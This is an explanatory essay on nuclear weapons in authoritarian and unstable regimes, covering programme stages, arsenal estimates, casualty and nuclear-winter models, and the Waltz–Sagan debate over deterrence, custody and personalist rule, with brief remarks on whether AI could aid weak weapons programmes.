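# Nuclear weapons in unstable regimes, and whether AI makes catastrophic misuse more likely or more deadly

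## What nuclear weapons require, who holds them, and how the risk breaks down

A single nuclear weapon can destroy the centre of a city, and nine states have such weapons. Some of the nine are dictatorships, and in one, the army has seized power since the country's first nuclear test. Several other governments have tried to build a bomb and given up. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer expert questions and carry out long technical tasks might help more governments obtain nuclear weapons. They might also make the governments that already have these weapons more likely to use them, on purpose or by mistake.

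### The stages of a nuclear programme

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). It then has to turn the material into a device that will detonate, a step known as weaponization, and it needs a missile, aircraft or other vehicle to deliver the device.

Analysts widely regard producing the material as the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges. According to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, centrifuges can produce both the low-enriched uranium used in power reactors and the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. Plutonium, the other weapons material, forms in reactor fuel, and a separate plant has to extract it. Either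 route takes industrial sites, years of work and purchases that suppliers and intelligence agencies may notice. Reactors are hard to hide from satellites. Centrifuge halls are smaller and easier to hide, and Iran kept two enrichment sites secret until outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009.

Weaponization is a much smaller effort. Specialists can do most of it in ordinary-looking buildings, with little visible to satellites, though seismographs around the world would detect a full nuclear test. Delivery falls somewhere in between, because engineers can design a missile out of sight but have to test-fly it before anyone will trust it.

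Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. Chemical weapons come from the same industry as pesticides and plastics, and much of the equipment for biological work is standard in vaccine plants and research laboratories. Both kinds of programme cost far less than a nuclear one and are easier to pass off as civilian. The main obstacles are skill, safe handling and effective delivery, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of what holds a programme back than it is for nuclear weapons. The deadliest chemical attacks have killed thousands of people, while a biological weapon might fail entirely or, if it spread from person to person, kill people far beyond its target. Of the two treaties banning these weapons, only the chemical one has an international inspectorate to check compliance.

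### The nine nuclear-armed states and the treaty

The standard public count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these estimates for January 2026:

| State | First test | Warheads available for use | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
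| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Analysts infer these numbers from the forces they can observe and the fissile material each state has probably produced. The estimates are least certain for the governments that disclose the least. Israel neither confirms nor denies having weapons. North Korea may have material for at least 90 warheads, and Kristensen and Korda think it has probably assembled about 60. Even the American and Russian figures are less certain than they were, because the last treaty under which the two countries exchanged data expired in February 2026.

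North Korea and Pakistan, the two states most often discussed as unstable or unpredictable nuclear powers, hold just over 2 percent of the usable warheads. Russia and the United States hold almost all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, ready for launch at short notice.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, calls this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain" and says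 it is under strain after a third review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Parties without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They declare what they hold, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they measure and see. Because the treaty does not forbid enrichment, a government can lawfully build much of the industry that a weapon would need, and the safeguards are meant to give warning if it diverts the material. That warning depends on inspectors having access, and they have not been able to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to the 90 percent that the Arms Control Association's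 *The U.S. War on Iran* gives as weapons-grade.

### Authoritarian, unstable and personalist governments

A nuclear state can be authoritarian without being unstable, or unstable without being authoritarian, though discussions of dangerous nuclear states often confuse the two. An authoritarian government holds power without free elections or independent courts to restrain it. An unstable one is at risk of a coup, a revolt, civil war or a contested succession. China today is authoritarian and, as far as outsiders can tell, stable. Pakistan had an elected government when the army overthrew it within a day in October 1999, seventeen months after the country tested nuclear weapons. Authoritarian rule raises doubts about whether anyone can stop a bad decision, while instability raises doubts about custody, meaning physical and organisational control over weapons and material.

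That second doubt is strongest in a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments and policy without an effective check from party or army. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi, which pursued nuclear weapons until 2003, was one. In a party dictatorship or a military junta, the leader has colleagues with power of their own. Matt Korda of SIPRI warns that a drift towards authoritarianism in some nuclear-armed states makes crises less predictable, because leaders in such systems may not receive accurate information. This is an expert judgement about how officials pass bad news upward, and it applies most strongly where they owe their posts to one person.

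### The risk chain

A weapons programme can only kill people if several things happen in sequence. Writing the sequence as a product makes it easier to see which part of it AI might change:

**expected deaths per decade = attempts × success × misuse × deaths**

*Attempts* is the number of governments that try to acquire weapons in a decade. *Success* is the chance that an attempt produces a weapon. *Misuse* is the chance of use, loss or accident over ten years once a government has weapons. *Deaths* is the number of people who would die in such an event. For states that already have arsenals, the number of those states replaces attempts and success in the formula.

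The figures in the next table are invented, and only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Invented case | Attempts or holders | Success | Misuse | Deaths | Expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable programmes | 2 | 80% | 5% | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, with success certain | 2 | 100% | 5% | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Weak programmes | 2 | 10% | 5% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| The same, with success tripled | 2 | 30% | 5% | 500,000 | 15,000 |
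| Existing arsenals | 9 | already armed | 1% | 500,000 | 45,000 |
| The same, with misuse doubled | 9 | already armed | 2% | 500,000 | 90,000 |

If capable programmes already succeed four times in five, perfect technical help can raise their success rate to 100 percent at most, which increases the expected deaths they cause by a quarter. Weak programmes have far more room to improve, and tripling their success rate triples the expected deaths they cause, although from a low base. With these numbers, adding one percentage point to the chance of misuse in existing arsenals outweighs both effects. Different inputs would change that ranking, so much of the disagreement about AI is about how likely weak programmes are to succeed and how likely misuse is in armed states.

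The formula treats the factors as independent, although one government's success may prompt a rival's attempt. It also groups use, loss and accident together. A careful calculation would estimate each separately, because they differ greatly in how many people they kill. A stolen weapon or a missing stock of material kills nobody until someone uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (2026) raises the possibility that the Iranian authorities could lose control of such materials during the war, and that terrorist groups or other states could obtain them.

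Multiplying attempts, success and misuse gives the likelihood of disaster, measured as the number expected in a decade. The number of deaths per disaster gives the scale. Risks that differ in both can have the same expected deaths. A one-in-100 chance of 500,000 deaths and a one-in-100,000 chance of 500 million both come to 5,000. Few people would regard these as the same danger, and they call for different precautions. Anyone who claims that AI makes nuclear weapons "more dangerous" should therefore specify whether it would change the likelihood or the scale.

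### How many people would die

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities destroyed by nuclear weapons, and the high estimates of the dead are almost twice the low ones. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) traces the low estimates, about 70,000 in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki, to American work in the 1940s. The high estimates, about 140,000 and 70,000, come from a 1977 re-estimate that included people the earlier count had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced labourers. Wellerstein sees no good reason to assume that the true numbers are halfway between the two.

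Estimates for a modern city come from models. *Nuclear war between Israel and Iran*, a study of hypothetical strikes, estimates that a 15-kiloton weapon, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would kill about 158,000 of the 1.1 million people in the Iranian city of Karaj. A 500-kiloton weapon would kill about 891,000. The larger weapon has 33 times the yield but kills less than six times as many people, because much of its force falls on people whom a smaller weapon would already have killed or on land where few people live.

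Population density can matter as much as yield. The Journalist's Resource, summarising work by researchers at the University of Colorado, Rutgers and UCLA, reports that one 15-kiloton weapon would immediately kill an estimated 400,000 people or more in the densest city in the United States. *Human Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Detonations in New Delhi (India)* (Desai, Bell and colleagues, 2021) models a 25-kiloton weapon and finds 3.36 million people within reach of some effect, most of them with lighter injuries. About 423,000 were in the zone that rescuers could not expect to enter, but this is not a death toll, and the model does not account for shelter from buildings. Taken together, the models suggest that one weapon on a large city would kill between 100,000 and a million people. A burst at ground level adds radioactive fallout, and RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University,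 estimates that one such burst in a city could cause about as many cancer deaths as some limited wars fought with more weapons.

*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites an estimate that a regional war in which India and Pakistan used a hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons would directly kill more than 21 million people. It also cites estimates that 260 million people would not have enough food two years after that war, and that 5.3 billion would not have enough two years after a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons. In the models behind the food estimates, burning cities send soot above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out, and the soot dims sunlight for years and cuts harvests.

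The famine figures depend heavily on modellers' assumptions about the war and how people would respond to it. One scenario for a war between India and Pakistan leaves about 2 billion people without food, but it assumes the two countries explode 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each, and they now own about 360 warheads of all sizes. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) says a state is more likely to use about half its arsenal, and suggests 150 warheads as a baseline for a regional war. The models also assume that all international food trade stops. In the hundred-weapon case, average crop production falls by about 7 percent, and the world would still grow enough for everyone if countries shared it evenly. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many or even all of the famine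 deaths, but also other work that finds even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt trade.

The physics is also in dispute. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the same hundred-weapon war for *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, the climate effect was similar to that in earlier studies. When they simulated the fires themselves, the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, most of it stayed low enough for the weather to remove, and no nuclear winter followed. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on what high soot would do, but, as *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains, they disagree about how much soot the cities would produce and what kind of fire would burn. Members of the earlier team objected that the Los Alamos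 group had simulated only 40 minutes of fire, in an area with less to burn than a city centre. A study from Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found anything from minimal to significant cooling, depending on where the weapons fell and how the fires developed, according to ZME Science.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the split is between university scientists and weapons laboratories, and sympathises with the university scientists. The difference in employers is a reason to check each side's assumptions, but it doesn't show how high smoke would rise. The National Academies committee declined to choose between the two sides, ran no models and excluded fallout from its scope. A United Nations scientific panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

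Until the dispute is settled, the firmer estimate for a regional war fought against cities is tens of millions of direct deaths. Famine might add far fewer deaths than that, or many times more. A government with its first few weapons could cause harm on the scale of one or several cities. Killing tens of millions of people or more would almost certainly require one of the existing arsenals.

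## The view that nuclear weapons make even dictators cautious

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong Il all had them. One explanation is that a nuclear-armed ruler fears other countries' weapons too much to take large risks with his own. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz used this idea to argue that the slow spread of the weapons would make war less likely. Few specialists went as far, and Paul Pillar describes Waltz as an outlier on the subject in *Waltz and Iranian Nukes*, published in The National Interest. If Waltz was right, the chance of misuse is low for almost any government that gets the bomb, and technical help that let more governments build one would add less to the danger than it first appears.

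### How fear of retaliation restrains a ruler

Waltz starts from the premise that rulers want "to have a country that they can continue to rule". In a conventional war, defeat is usually distant and does limited harm, so a leader who expects to win may reasonably gamble. Nuclear weapons make that gamble more dangerous because an enemy can destroy cities without first beating the army that protects them. Waltz concludes that attacking a nuclear-armed state makes sense only to someone who is sure it will not retaliate.

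Critics of deterrence have long asked why anyone would retaliate, since a country that has already lost cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's and may bring on a second attack. Waltz answered that the attacker would have to risk his own cities on the assumption that his victim would reason this way, and that a small doubt is enough to stop him. Suppose a ruler would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as he would gain from a successful attack. The attack is then a bad bet if the chance of retaliation is above about 1 percent. (In general, the break-even chance is G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L the loss.) Waltz did not think rulers needed to make this calculation, or even to be rational in any demanding sense, as long as they were averse to catastrophe.

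By the same reasoning, a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 percent of them, but it would not guarantee destroying the rest. An attacker has to know how many warheads there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them first. Waltz suggests that a poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies guess that it has more. Even two or three surviving warheads could be ruinous. When Waltz wrote, for example, more than a quarter of Syria's people lived in three cities.

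If this is right, the ruler's character matters little. Waltz's examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, the two leaders who were then most often called irrational. Amin stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Qaddafi accepted mediation after Egyptian air strikes in July 1977. But Amin is an awkward example, because his army invaded Tanzania in October 1978 and the Tanzanians had driven him from power by April 1979. Waltz could fairly answer that Tanzania had no nuclear weapons, and that leaders are more likely to make this kind of mistake in conventional war.

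Waltz applied the same argument to different dictatorships over the years. He later debated Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, in a book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest, points out that the 1995 edition predicted that a nuclear-armed Libya would be cautious, and that the later edition changed the country in that passage to Iraq. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012), Waltz made the argument about Iran, which he thought was in the hands of "perfectly sane ayatollahs who want to survive". He did not expect them to give a bomb to terrorists, because they could not control what the terrorists did with it and investigators might trace the material back to Iran.

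A dictator may have more to lose than other leaders, because he may face prison or death if he falls, while a defeated prime minister goes into opposition. But the same motive becomes dangerous when he is about to fall anyway, because retaliation can then take little from him. Waltz thought nuclear weapons would have deterred Hitler in 1939, but admitted that it was easy to imagine Hitler firing them in 1945. He argued, however, that subordinates stop obeying a ruler who is plainly finished, noting that Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945 and nobody responded. He also argued that no enemy would push a nuclear-armed state to total defeat. A foreign government might well hold back, but rebels and rival generals are less likely to, since they want the ruler to fall.

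### Weapons in unstable hands

Waltz had other reasons for not worrying much about internal struggles. A bomb takes years to build, so governments that may not last the year rarely start. Soldiers who want to hold or seize power prefer troops and aircraft. A programme that began in calmer times can continue through turmoil, as Pakistan's did through the coup of 1977, but Waltz could not see whom a faction would aim at or how a nuclear explosion would help it to govern. He conceded that one side in a civil war might fire at the other's stronghold, and called this a national tragedy, not an international one. That judgement is about escalation and does not change how many people in the city would die.

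Waltz expected weak governments to guard their weapons closely, because an accidental launch could bring retaliation on the whole country. They would also have few weapons to guard. He argued that any state able to build a bomb must have trained scientists and engineers who can also look after it. AI could weaken this argument if a government used it to make up for experts it lacked. A more basic problem is that Waltz explains why a government would want tight custody but does not show that it could achieve it. His explanation is weakest when several groups each claim to be the government.

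Waltz's claim was about large wars. In *Iran and the Bomb* (2012), he replied to Colin Kahl, who expected a nuclear-armed Iran to sponsor more terrorism, and accepted that stability might come with more low-level conflict.

### Mueller's case that the bomb has mattered little

John Mueller, another American political scientist, is also less alarmed, but for different reasons. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he argues that nuclear weapons have influenced history much less than their admirers or critics suppose. He thinks the great powers had enough other reasons to avoid another world war after 1945. Most governments capable of building a bomb have decided that it would bring them expense and trouble, and those that built one have found few uses for it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

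Mueller adds that the fear of proliferation has itself led to deaths. His main example is Iraq, where the United States and its allies justified years of sanctions and then the 2003 invasion largely by citing the danger of weapons of mass destruction. Later research discredited the highest estimates of child deaths under the sanctions, but the war alone killed well over a hundred thousand people.

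Waltz and Mueller agree about how worried to be, but for different reasons. Waltz credits the bomb with keeping the peace, while Mueller thinks the peace had other causes. If Mueller is right, the peace is poor evidence that the bomb restrains anyone. His argument is most useful for judging how many governments will try to build nuclear weapons. If few want them, making them easier to build may not change much. His argument is less reassuring about a dictator who does want them.

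### China's bomb

Mao Zedong's China is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. In 1957, Mao told an audience in Moscow that socialism would survive a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. His Great Leap Forward then caused a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how Washington reacted to the prospect of Mao with a bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the "worst event of the 1960s" and the most historically important. Officials feared that China's neighbours would move closer to it and that India and Japan would build their own bombs. CIA analysts thought that more nuclear states would mean more chances for "irrational and desperate action".

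The Kennedy administration seriously considered attacking China before it had nuclear weapons. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed measures that ranged from propaganda and blockade to conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target, although their covering memo called overt force unrealistic. That June Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary of a possible "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) compares this passage with the official published record, which omits it. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", the same argument Waltz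 made eighteen years later. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, and wondered whether China would shoot down the aircraft.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first civilian official to analyse in detail the idea of attacking China's nuclear facilities. He found that an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years, might miss unidentified sites, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. His superior, Walt Rostow, sent the study to the White House as *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964) and described it as the broad consensus of the agencies that had discussed it. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was harder to persuade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep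 China Nuclear-Free*, he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson think it unclear whether he meant the strike or further study of it.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation that the United States not launch an unprovoked attack alone. A last approach to the Soviet Union failed, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Robert Johnson had been right to worry about the targets, because American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were watching a supposed reactor at Baotou. China made its bomb from uranium enriched at another plant, which the analysts believed was behind schedule.

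China promised on the day of its 1964 test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who predicted caution were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. Waltz goes further, saying that China became "much less bellicose" once it had the bomb. The record only partly supports him. China had fought the United States in Korea and India in the Himalayas before 1964, but in March 1969, with a small nuclear arsenal, it ambushed Soviet troops on a disputed border island. That August Moscow threatened its nuclear sites, and in 1979 China invaded Vietnam. Robert Johnson had also predicted restraint because he thought Chinese leaders were already careful and militarily weak, so their restraint after the test does not show that the bomb caused it.

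One of the American fears partly came true. India carried out a nuclear test in 1974 and Pakistan followed, though Japan never built a bomb. Waltz attributed the Indian and Pakistani programs to each country's fear of an armed rival. Mao, despite his alarming rhetoric and terrible record at home, held nuclear weapons for twelve years without using one in war. This is a single case, and Mao's enemies were much stronger than he was.

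### Whether the forces would survive and who controls them

Waltz set three conditions for a nuclear force that deters safely. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be protected against accidental or unauthorized launch. A new nuclear state may struggle to meet all three conditions at once. If it keeps a handful of missiles at known bases, its leaders may feel they have to use them before they lose them. Scattering the missiles means trusting more officers with them, which a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to do.

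Waltz replied that small weapons are easy to hide, that a few are easier to control than thousands, and that every existing nuclear power had come through a period with crude forces. How easy weapons are to hide depends on detection technology, which has improved since 1981. Waltz also relies on a government with firm control of its armed forces to prevent theft and rogue launches, but on disobedient generals to stop a Hitler. These assumptions are in tension because the firmer the control, the less likely it is that anyone will refuse a mad order. In a personalist regime, the leader has usually removed the people who might refuse.

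Sagan's reply, that military organisations have habits and interests of their own, is aimed at the same weak point. A post on Arms Control Wonk, *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), calls the debate unfair to Waltz because Sagan has to be right only once. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of nine states had a one in a thousand chance of using a nuclear weapon in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in fifty years would be about 36 percent. That leaves a 64 percent chance of no use, so one might well see decades without nuclear war whether Waltz were right or the risk were uncomfortably high.

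Waltz never claimed that deterrence was perfect. He expected a nuclear war between minor powers to stay limited because a few explosions would make everyone involved more cautious, and he weighed the risk of such a war against the conventional wars that deterrence would prevent. No one has seen how governments behave after the first explosions in such a war.

### Fear or a taboo

Nina Tannenwald offers a rival explanation for why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she argues that a moral norm developed after that year and made their use seem unacceptable to leaders as well as the public. Her best evidence comes from wars, such as those in Vietnam and in Iraq in 1991, in which the United States did not use nuclear weapons even though its enemy had none. If revulsion explains that restraint, we can infer little from it about how a dictator who feels no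 such revulsion would act.

Waltz allowed that some inhibitions are "simply human", but he gave more weight to the danger that a few enemy weapons would survive an attack. He also thought fear could deter nuclear attacks on non-nuclear countries, because the attacker cannot know how other nuclear powers will respond. This explains reasonably well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had Soviet and Chinese backing. Iraq had no such protector in 1991, so that case better supports Tannenwald's view that a norm against nuclear use restrains states. Her side can add that even a dictator who does not share the norm can fear people who do, since he could lose allies and trade by breaking it.

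The American debate over China fits neither explanation neatly. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on China, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they were willing to consider the idea. But the written objections from Robert Johnson and others were about retaliation, escalation and world opinion, with little visible moral revulsion.

Which explanation is right may not matter much when a dictator faces a nuclear-armed enemy, because fear of retaliation alone could restrain him, but it matters a lot when the victim cannot retaliate and has no nuclear ally. The dictator would then have little fear of a nuclear reply and might feel no taboo against using the weapons, so the main restraint left would be what he expected the rest of the world to do to him.

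## The view that unstable regimes are likelier to use or lose their weapons

Most of Waltz's critics accept that rulers fear retaliation but doubt that this fear is enough, because other people guard and fire the weapons, and because a ruler can misread a crisis or lose control of his country. Their doubt rests on four separate arguments, about military organisations, one-man rule, custody, and rulers who are about to fall. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong, and some also apply to democracies.

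### Military organisations

In *More Will Be Worse* (2003), his main chapter in the book with Waltz, Sagan argues that even a rational leader who sincerely wants a safe arsenal may not get one. Large organisations work by routine and divide tasks among units with narrow goals, and those units also protect their own budgets and reputations.

One result may be pressure for preventive war, which means attacking a rival now for fear that it will be stronger later. Sagan expects officers to favour this more than civilians do, because they tend to think war will come eventually, their training teaches them to take the initiative, and somebody else will have to govern the defeated country. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force warned the Joint Chiefs that waiting would leave American survival to the whims of "proven barbarians". The next year a study group under the Joint Chiefs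 favoured deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. President Eisenhower rejected such ideas. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

The American record shows that officers leaned towards preventive war and that civilians could overrule them. Sagan worries about countries where civilians can't. He points to Pakistan, whose military-led government attacked India in 1965, hoping to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces. Waltz replied that soldiers are no keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. That fits the advice Truman received in late 1950, when his senior military and civilian advisers all recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea. Elected civilians also ordered some of the best-known preventive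 attacks on nuclear programmes, Israel's conventional strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, which is a difficulty for Sagan's argument. His argument would be stronger if records from a newer nuclear state showed generals pressing for a strike and civilians holding them back, and weaker if generals in power let a rival arm when they could have stopped it.

Sagan's other concern is accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Nuclear forces on alert fit this description. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana gave themselves the ability to launch their missiles without higher approval, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors. On 28 October, the North American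 air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded, and the warning was traced to a test tape that a radar operator had loaded.

Safety measures can create new dangers. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling above its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. A crash that set off a nuclear explosion would have looked like such an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission did crash near the base, but there was no nuclear explosion.

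All of this happened in the United States, which Sagan chose as a hard test because it is a rich democracy with a professional military under civilian control. He expects newer nuclear states to do worse because they have less money for safety devices, their secret programmes escape outside scrutiny, and neighbours have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. One United Nations inspector said a rifle bullet might set off Iraq's planned bomb.

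Mueller replied in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs, 2018) that people have predicted accidental wars and other nuclear disasters for decades and none has happened, so either "we are the luckiest people in history" or the risks have been exaggerated. But decades without nuclear war do not rule out a serious risk. A better reply to Sagan is that accidents need not lead to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and an Indian inquiry blamed officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan did not fire back. Sagan was right to expect the accident, and Waltz could say that both governments then behaved as he would have predicted. Researchers would need incident records to find out whether newer nuclear states have more accidents, but these states do not publish them, and the records may be incomplete because operators have good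 reasons not to report their own mistakes.

### One-man rule

Dictatorships differ a good deal in how readily they fight. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the American political scientist Jessica Weeks finds that some civilian dictatorships, where powerful colleagues can hold the leader to account for a foolish war, are no more belligerent overall than democracies. A junta's leader also answers to colleagues, but they are officers, who are less sceptical about using force. A personalist ruler has no colleagues who can hold him to account, and the men who reach that position tend to be ready to fight.

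Such a ruler is also likely to be badly informed. Rose McDermott describes how this happens in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), edited by Narang and Sagan. Because he fears a coup, he promotes people for loyalty, many of them relatives. They know they could be killed for delivering bad news, so they keep it to themselves. He becomes surer of his own judgement as everyone around him confirms it. According to Sagan's *Armed and Dangerous* (2018), Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980 without consulting his advisers and Kuwait in 1990 after consulting only his son-in-law. He had forbidden his intelligence agencies to report on the United States because he considered the subject his own "specialty".

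Some wider data also support this view. In *War is Bad Advice*, Radtke used data on 2,052 defence ministers to show that personalist regimes are more likely to have crony or fearful advisers, and that countries with such advisers get into more conflicts. This correlation doesn't prove that bad advice causes wars, because an aggressive ruler might both pick cronies and start wars. McDermott also argues that humiliation makes these rulers likely to seek revenge, but this is more speculative because the experiments behind it measured pride and shame in ordinary people.

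Waltz thought the danger of nuclear war so obvious that a "political leader or man in the street" could see it without an adviser. This is a fair reply to the Kuwait example. Even if Saddam doubted that the United States would fight for Kuwait, he could hardly have doubted what a nuclear weapon would do to Baghdad. It is a weaker reply to the problem of false alarms. When Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly announced an incoming missile in January 2018, American sensors showed nothing and officers quickly reported the error. Sagan points out that North Korea has no independent satellite warning to correct such a mistake, and that an officer who admitted one might be executed. North Korean doctrine calls for striking first if an American attack seems imminent and unavoidable, so a false alarm could lead its ruler to fire out of the same fear that Waltz expects to make rulers cautious.

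There are very few cases to test this argument on. Sagan counts only Stalin, from 1949 to 1953, and Kim Jong Un as rulers with this kind of personal control over nuclear weapons, so the statistics come from conventional disputes. Documents showing that such a ruler acted in a nuclear crisis on reports his officers knew to be false would strongly support the argument. Evidence that his officers brought him unwelcome warnings and he backed down would count against it.

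One person can hold this power in a democracy too. An American president can order a nuclear launch without the consent of Congress or the cabinet. But advisers who contradict a president risk only their jobs, and the president has other sources of information, so he is less likely than an autocrat to be misinformed when he decides whether to launch.

The habits that make personalist rulers dangerous also make them bad at building weapons. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, cites research showing that such rulers are more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons and less likely to get them. Inspectors who visited Libya's nuclear sites in 2003 found smuggled centrifuges still in their packing crates. One-man rule raises the number of attempts to build a weapon and the chance of misuse, but lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Technical help that made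 up for this incompetence would therefore put more weapons in the hands of the rulers who worry Sagan most.

### Custody and the always/never dilemma

Every nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. Narang (2020) credits the American political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. Most measures that reduce the risk of one failure increase the risk of the other. A government that worries about a surprise attack will keep its weapons assembled, spread them out and let officers fire if the capital is destroyed, while one that worries about theft or mutiny will store warheads apart from missiles and require several people to approve each step.

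In Narang and Sagan's collection, Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver sort the smaller nuclear powers by when officers in the field gain the practical ability to fire, with or without permission. The evidence is thin for France, Israel and North Korea.

| When officers gain the ability to fire | States |
|---|---|
| Already in peacetime | United Kingdom, France |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea |
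| Late in a crisis | China, India, Israel, South Africa (until it disarmed) |

Britain is one of the two democracies with the loosest controls over firing nuclear weapons. A British submarine on patrol carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the submarine loses contact with the government, and the crew can fire without a code from London. Britain relies on its officers' professionalism and on there being no doubt about who the government is.

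Pakistan and North Korea cannot be so sure of that second condition. They keep tight control of their weapons in peacetime, partly because they fear trouble at home, and loosen it in a crisis because they fear a stronger enemy. Arceneaux and Feaver think a crisis is a particularly bad time to loosen control, because the enemy may see the movement of warheads as preparation for an attack, military commanders gain more say over what happens next, and nobody has reliable information. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) also warns that governments with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals in a crisis.

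Sagan reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam gave officers of his Special Security Organization authority to fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. Some optimists had assumed that a dictator would never give his officers this much power. On 28 January, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. The Iraqi officers could have mistaken a large explosion in Baghdad for a nuclear attack.

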